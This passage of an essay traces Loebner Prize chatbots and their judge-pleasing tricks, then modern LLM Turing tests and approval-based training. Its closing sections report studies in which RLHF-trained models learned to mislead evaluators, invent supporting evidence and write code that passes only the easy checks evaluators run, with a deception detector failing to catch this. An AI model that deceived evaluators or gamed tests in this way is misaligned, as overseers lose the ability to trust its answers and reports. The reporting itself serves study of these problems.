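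ChatScript let Suzette check whether the user had typed the same thing within the last 20 exchanges. Suzette also kept a running score of how much it was supposed to like the user, which the Wilcoxes called its "emotion chip". Compliments, agreement and long sentences raised the score, while insults, changes of subject and refusals to answer lowered it. The Wilcoxes built this feature after reading logs in which men made sexual and abusive remarks to Suzette, so that it could warn these users and eventually hang up on them. Some apologised, apparently thinking they had offended a real person.

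Suzette only had to detect that the judge was repeating himself, which is easy for a computer, and then respond as an annoyed person might. It didn't need to know what an election is. Repeated questions would probably have exposed Weintraub's program or ALICE, but they prompted Suzette's most human behaviour.

Wilcox has given more than one explanation of the vote. In their 2011 and 2013 articles, he and Sue credited Suzette's emotional responses. The Slashdot announcement, written soon after the contest, suggests that the judge "confused himself" and describes the confederate in that round as vague and "all over the place". In 2014 Wilcox listed three causes: a foolish judge, Suzette's emotion code and a human trying to seem as unlike a human as possible. None of these accounts quotes the judge. He had to choose between two partners, so a strange-sounding confederate would have improved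 Suzette's chances however Suzette behaved, and nobody can now separate that effect from the effect of her anger.

Suzette only tied with Cleverbot for second place on points, but it was the only program that a judge chose over a human, and under the rules that meant it won outright. Wilcox thought Suzette's second round should have been enough to win by itself, but under the points system it was not.

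### What the bots could work out

Stalling was much less useful in the qualifying test, where a program had to finish in the top four to reach the final. The test included questions such as what a hammer is for, how many letters a name has, and what the questioner had said earlier about a friend. In 2010 Suzette scored 11 points and its nearest rival 7.5.

One type of question shows a program doing something closer to reasoning. It states that Tom is taller than Mary, who is taller than Jim, and asks whether Mary or Jim is shorter. Suzette handled such questions with three rules:

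1. The first rule broke the statement into separate facts and stored them as `(Tom tall Mary)` and `(Mary tall Jim)`.
2. The second found the two names in the question, recognised "short" as the opposite of "tall", and searched the stored facts for the pair in reverse. It found that Mary is taller than Jim and answered "Jim".
3. The third dealt with the related question of who is the tallest.

The rules worked for many other adjectives, and the answer depended on what the user had just said, so no one could have written it in advance. This ability was real, though narrow, and HeX's and Jabberwacky's authors described nothing like it in their programs.

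Wilcox complained that the qualifying test and the final measured almost unrelated things. In 2013 he had not finished his chatbot Rose, so he entered a shell of 2,500 rules, about a fifth of the eventual program, designed for the usual qualifying questions. That year the organisers switched without warning to questions more like those people ask in conversation, and Rose only just qualified, in fourth place. It finished third in the final.

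The Wilcoxes knew where their programs were weak, and in 2011 they published advice for judges. They advised against asking the program for simple opinions or letting it choose the subject. They suggested asking about everyday cause and effect, such as what happens when someone pours a lot of water onto a flat table, or asking the program to put an "x" at the end of every word in its next reply.

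The Wilcoxes also tried to make the later bots respond to more of what users said. Suzette had about 320 topics, most with only four to ten gambits, and the Wilcoxes admitted that these were more like rants. Angela had only 100 topics, but it had 116 gambits on shopping alone, and nearly a third of its rules were direct follow-ups, compared with 16 per cent in Suzette. Over 1,500 of those follow-ups answered the question "why?", which Suzette and Rosette could usually only dodge. The Wilcoxes thought Angela was much the better conversationalist, but Suzette won. Wilcox blamed Angela's loss on a change made for phones, which caused it to treat a blank line as "OK" and carry on talking. One judge pressed the return key several times to space out the text and got a stream of unprompted remarks. Wilcox also wondered whether the judges were reluctant to call a talking cat the most human.

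Rosette was a more opinionated character than Suzette, and the Wilcoxes built it in a hurry. They reported 10,000 rules in their 2013 article, though Wilcox later put the figure at around 16,000. Rose had about 11,300 when Wilcox described it shortly before the 2014 final. Only 11 per cent were gambits and 71 per cent were responders, so Rose depended less than Suzette on steering the conversation and more on having an answer. Rose won the final against three other finalists, including Mitsuku. In an account published by Canterbury Christ Church University, one of the four judges called Rose the deserving winner but gave no example of what it had said. He also had to cope with distractions, including two television crews and an audience.

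### Mitsuku

Worswick began Mitsuku in 2005 and wrote it in AIML, the format Wallace had designed for ALICE. Much of what he added was more rules of the kind ALICE already had. Wilcox, who considered Mitsuku his most dangerous rival, put it at around 220,000 rules in 2014, compared with perhaps 130,000 for ALICE, and noted that Worswick had spent a long time testing and refining them.

Mitsuku also remembered more about the user. Travis Nelson, head of product at Pandorabots, the company behind Mitsuku, explained the method to Link (2020), in *How Human Can You Make a Chatbot?* The program splits "I like tea" into a fixed part, "I like", and a variable part, "tea", which it saves. It can then answer correctly if the user later asks "What do I like?", or immediately ask what kind of tea. According to a rival entrant's blog post, Artificial Detective's *Turing Test 2017 results* (2017), only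 Mitsuku correctly answered "What is my occupation?" in the 2017 selection round. The rival's program also stored facts about users, but had no routine for identifying which of them was a job.

The 2018 selection round gives a fuller picture, because the organisers published every answer with its score. Martin (2018), in *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*, records 11 programs answering the same 20 questions for up to two points each. Mitsuku came second with 25 points, behind Ron Lee's Tutor with 27. These are some of its answers:

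| Question | Mitsuku's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| How many letters are in "abracadabra"? | "There are 11 letters in abracadabra." | 2 |
| Where should one look for love? | "On the internet." | 2 |
| Who said "I have a dream"? | "You just said that!" | 1 |
| What is the third angle of a triangle with angles of 90 and 30 degrees? | "Earth is the third planet." | 0 |
| What do people hold in a handshake? | "I think about computer programming a lot." | 0 |

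The first answer is correct, and the second is a joke that also answers the question. "You just said that!" avoids the question but fits its wording, and it earned half marks. The word "third" evidently triggered the reply about Earth, which would have suited almost any other question about planets. Mitsuku also failed two questions that depended on working out what a word referred to. In one, it was told that someone had gone to the toilet during a film "because it was too long" and was asked what was too long. It replied with something like a dictionary definition of "long".

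A polite admission of ignorance could score as well as a correct answer. Tutor received two points for saying that it was not sure who had a dream, the same score as another program, Aidan, received for naming Martin Luther King. A third program, Momo, said "I don't know who" and received one. Momo was the only entrant to answer both questions about reference correctly, with "The chicken" and "The film", but it finished eighth. A program that sounded plausible over 20 questions could therefore beat one that solved the harder problems.

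Entrants did not have to hide that they were programs, at least at this stage. When asked "Do you have any legs?" from Martin's list, Mitsuku claimed to have two and received full marks. Arckon also received full marks after answering that it had none because it was a program.

In the final, Worswick did pay attention to how human Mitsuku seemed. Wallace (2017) announced the result on a developers' forum in *Steve Worswick wins Loebner Prize 2017!* and noted that no program had fooled a judge. One reply in the thread was advice to entrants not to send a lot of text instantly, which another member identified as Worswick's. Mitsuku had waited longer before longer replies, and one judge had said this made it more humanlike. Some rivals had produced two or three lines in less than a second. Another member added that a slow program gives the judge fewer chances to catch it out. A different member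 objected that winning on reply speed or typing errors would be a poor victory.

Nelson told Link that Pandorabots thinks chatbots should identify themselves as bots, and that it was not trying to trick anyone into believing they were talking to a human. Mitsuku's public version followed this policy when Link talked to it, saying that it did not really feel emotions "like you humans". The policy fit awkwardly with a contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people, though Mitsuku could win without fooling any of them.

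Chatbots did not have to pass as human to win the 2019 contest. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) describes a four-day public event with 17 chatbots. There were no confederates, and the public judged the chatbots knowing they were all programs. Mitsuku won both the Loebner Prize, still awarded for the most human-like chatbot, and a separate prize for the best chatbot overall.

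Evasive answers could still please people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. When Link asked Mitsuku whether someone had created it, it answered, "They might have." Pressed for a name, it said, "Donald Trump. I thought I told you already." Link knew that Worswick had created Mitsuku, and praised the reply as a clever non sequitur.

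## Impressing the judge without conversing better

Since 1991, judges had rewarded replies that, like the one Link enjoyed, dodged a direct question. A judge's ranking is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the ability to converse, which means giving replies that depend on what the other person said and meant. The charge against the winners is that they raised their rankings without improving this ability.

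Some of the devices that impressed judges also improved the conversation, while others didn't. Faking typing errors or choosing a forgiving topic doesn't improve a program's understanding. But Mitsuku's memory for what a user liked and Suzette's rules for comparing people's heights let those programs answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong. HeX's skipping of used replies falls somewhere in between, since it hid a sign of the machine but also spared the user from reading the same sentence twice. A rough test is whether a device would be useful to someone who knew they were talking to a program, as jokes would be but typing errors would not.

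### Bigger springs

Shieber thought the prize itself encouraged the wrong kind of work. He compared it with the Kremer prize, which the British industrialist Henry Kremer set up in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. A team won it in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor. Shieber argued that such a prize works when its purpose is clear and its task is just beyond current technology, and that Loebner's prize met neither condition.

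Shieber then imagined a prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, with Loebner's rule that someone must win every year. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, in time for the next one, so everybody builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Epstein had said much the same in 1991 about the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber argued that useful work does get done in such a period, but a yearly contest cannot detect work like Leonardo's studies of anatomy and birds, which would not have helped anyone jump higher.

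An invented example shows how the timetable affects an entrant's choices. Two programmers each have 40 working weeks a year and a program that judges score at 20 out of 100. Each week spent on tricks adds half a point, up to a ceiling of 50. Work on understanding doesn't change the score until the programmer has put in 200 weeks, when it jumps to 80. The programmer who works only on tricks scores 40 at the first contest and 50 at the next three. The one who works only on understanding scores 20 at the first four contests, then wins the fifth by 80 to 50. A third programmer, who splits every year evenly, scores 30 at the first contest, takes three years to reach 50, and needs ten to finish the work on understanding. Real programmers are worse off because they don't know whether 200 weeks will be enough.

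Shieber did not think an easier task would solve the problem. He pointed to the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of American government tests for programs that process text, where entrants had moved towards keyword spotting and template matching because the tests rewarded those methods. He wanted a committee to occasionally give an award for discoveries that contributed to Turing's goal, even if they didn't improve a program's chances in a contest. When Weintraub won again in 1992, Shieber added a postscript saying that "bigger springs had prevailed".

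Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that the annual award gave entrants time for long-term goals, since there would always be another contest. His argument fits the programmer in the invented example, who loses four times and wins the fifth. He added that the crudeness of the early winners would encourage others to enter. He also defended attempts to fly with springs. Mozart complained in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside, and Loebner suggested that a determined attempt to fly with springs might have led people to understand stress and strain sooner, and so to build more comfortable coaches.

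The contest lasted long enough to test the argument about patience, and the results count against it. Twenty-eight years after Weintraub's first win, the prize went to Mitsuku, which still matched patterns to stored replies in a format from the 1990s. The number of entrants fell from six to three in the second year, although 17 programs took part in 2019. Loebner's defence of springs holds up better, because AIML and ChatScript are tools others can use to build chatbots, whatever they contribute to the science of intelligence. He also said his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed but never formally tried.

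### The same programs with different judges

If the rankings mostly measured conversational ability, different judges should have ranked the same programs in roughly the same order. The 2011 and 2013 contests had a junior panel as well as the adult one, which allows a small check of this.

| Year | Adult panel, best first | Junior panel, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Rosette, Zoe, Chip Vivant, Tutor | Tutor and Zoe (tied), Chip Vivant, Rosette |
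| 2013 | Mitsuku, Tutor, Rose, Izar | Mitsuku and Tutor (tied), Rose, Izar |

In 2011 the junior panel ranked the adults' winner last and the adults' last choice tied for first. This reversal is weak evidence against the adults' ranking, because the junior panel had only four members and a random ranking of the four programs would put the adults' winner last one time in four. In 2013 the two panels almost agreed. The 2011 reversal also doesn't show which panel judged conversation better.

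The 2008 contest, at the University of Reading, is more informative because some judges published the questions they had asked. Each judge had five minutes to chat with two hidden partners on a split screen, or about two and a half minutes per partner. Fred Roberts's program Elbot convinced three of the twelve judges that it was human, and won. Two other programs convinced one judge each.

Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009), who were judges that day, reported in *Turing's Imitation Game* that a couple of questions were usually enough to expose a program. Floridi opened one conversation with "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" The human partner objected that the conversation should not have mentioned bodily contact. Jabberwacky answered, "We live in eternity. So, yeah, no. We don't believe." Neither answered the question, but only someone who understood it could have made the human's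 objection. Floridi also asked how many CDs would fit in a jewellery box, and Taddeo asked whether Oxford is north of London if London is south of Oxford.

Other judges asked "are you a computer?" and "do you believe in God?" Floridi and colleagues called such questions useless, because a person and a program could each say yes or no. They were equally critical of "what do you do for a living?", which a program can answer without understanding anything. Whalen had stored an answer to that question for his night cleaner character in 1995. Floridi and colleagues thought poor questions probably explained why some programs fooled some judges, but they did not link particular questions to the three votes Elbot received. They gave the computers they tested a score of zero, though they agreed that Elbot deserved the prize more than its rivals.

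Three judges out of twelve is 25 per cent, which some accounts describe as close to a 30 per cent pass mark. The 30 per cent figure comes from Turing's forecast of how often questioners would be wrong by 2000. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, he did not make the forecast part of the test.

The entrants had a good answer to these complaints, which was that they had done the imitation the contest required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing proposed his game because he thought the question it replaced was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. A programmer who fakes typing errors is playing Turing's game. Even Shieber, who wanted to replace the prize, thought Weintraub had deserved it for finding the loophole. Loebner's own claim for the test was modest. In a letter to Salon (2003), he defended it as one measure of intelligence.

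This is a better defense of the entrants than of the ranking. Turing chose conversation because a judge can raise almost any human activity in it, so imitating a person well should take great ability. Imitation takes much less ability when the judge asks about jobs and religion for two and a half minutes or, like the judge who chose Suzette, spends most of a round repeating one question about an election.

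### Persona prompts

Large language models, which learn to produce text from statistical patterns in huge amounts of writing, have since done what no Loebner winner managed. They were not developed from the winners' scripts. The contest program most like them is MegaHAL, which also chose its words statistically. Shieber expected progress to come in roughly this way, from research that gave nobody an advantage in the yearly contest.

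*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 games with undergraduates and paid online participants. In each game, a judge chatted for up to five minutes with a person and a program side by side, then chose which was the person. Participants took turns as judges and confederates. Like Mitsuku, the programs waited before sending each message, and waited longer before long ones.

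The researchers gave two of the models two prompts, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to enter a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and added background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA served as a baseline to check that the judges could recognise a weak program. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program, not the person, as the human.

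| Program | With persona prompt | Without persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

A judge guessing at random would choose the program half the time, so judges took GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human more often than they did the real person. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 15-minute conversations. Judges chose GPT-5, using the same persona, in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

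Nobody entered the same program in the Loebner Prize with and without its typing errors or its life story, so the contest never produced a comparison like this. In this comparison the model stayed the same, and adding a description of a character doubled its score. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) had already found that GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6 to 50 per cent depending on the prompt.

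Jones and Bergen argue that a model could fail for superficial reasons but could not pass through superficial tricks alone, because each game compared it with a real person and it had to seem more human than about half of the people it met. This is partly right. An instruction to play a shy teenager is useless to a program that cannot follow instructions or keep up a conversation for 15 minutes, and ELIZA can do neither. But GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with or without a character to play, and the judges chose it half as often without one.

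The judges mostly behaved like those in Reading. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They often explained their choices by the partner's writing style, such as a typing error. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as the gibberish Weintraub had suggested in 1991, or told the model to ignore its instructions, but few tried either.

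Somebody still had to write the character, and in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. Other researchers are now studying the transcripts, as Hutchens studied those of the early contests. In *HAL* (2026), language models read 557 of the games, guessed which partner was human and listed what had helped them decide, as part of an effort to make models more humanlike.

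### Training on approval

Loebner entrants had to guess what judges would like, but developers of language models can measure what people like and train on it, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and the developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings, which are a proxy for the quality of the answers.

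In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes answers more correct or only more convincing. In one experiment, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned more if they chose correctly. After the model was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, the evaluators accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy hardly improved. When the model was wrong, they accepted its answer 70 per cent of the time, up from 47 per cent before the training. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence.

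A programming experiment gave a similar result. The evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness, and the model's code became harder to read. Both models were small and are now old, and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models mislead people. But they show that ordinary training can raise approval with little gain in correctness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the same pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top rating, while misleading language also increased.

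Developers also compete for approval on public leaderboards, where part of the score again depends on the judges. A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Many of the models are fixed versions that don't change over time, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses them to show that voters' standards have risen.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on the French government's version of such a site. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after the researchers controlled for the model, length, vocabulary and other features of style. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text raises an even chance of winning a vote to only about 53 per cent. But many models have similar scores, and adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least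 ten places in the ranking. The link with bold was much weaker in conversations of more than one exchange.

The Arena leaderboard has corrected for style by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), but this doesn't prevent every way of fitting a model to the voters. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on the site and published only the best result. Correcting for style, such as bold text, also doesn't check whether answers are true. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that votes favour answers that seem helpful and put only weak pressure on models to be correct or honest.

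Wen and colleagues' model differs from the Loebner Prize winners in how it acquired its tricks. HeX was rude because Hutchens wrote rude lines for it, whereas the model learned to invent evidence without being told to, because convincing answers earned higher rewards. Jabberwacky came closest to this among the winners, since it insisted that it was human only because its users had said so. Anyone who suspected HeX of a trick could have looked for it in the script, but a trained model has no script. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly caught a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

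Current models also have a wide range of abilities that the winners lacked, and votes reflect those abilities as well as style. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French site's ranking with an index of models' scores on tests that do not use votes, and found a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Correcting for formatting did not raise the correlation.
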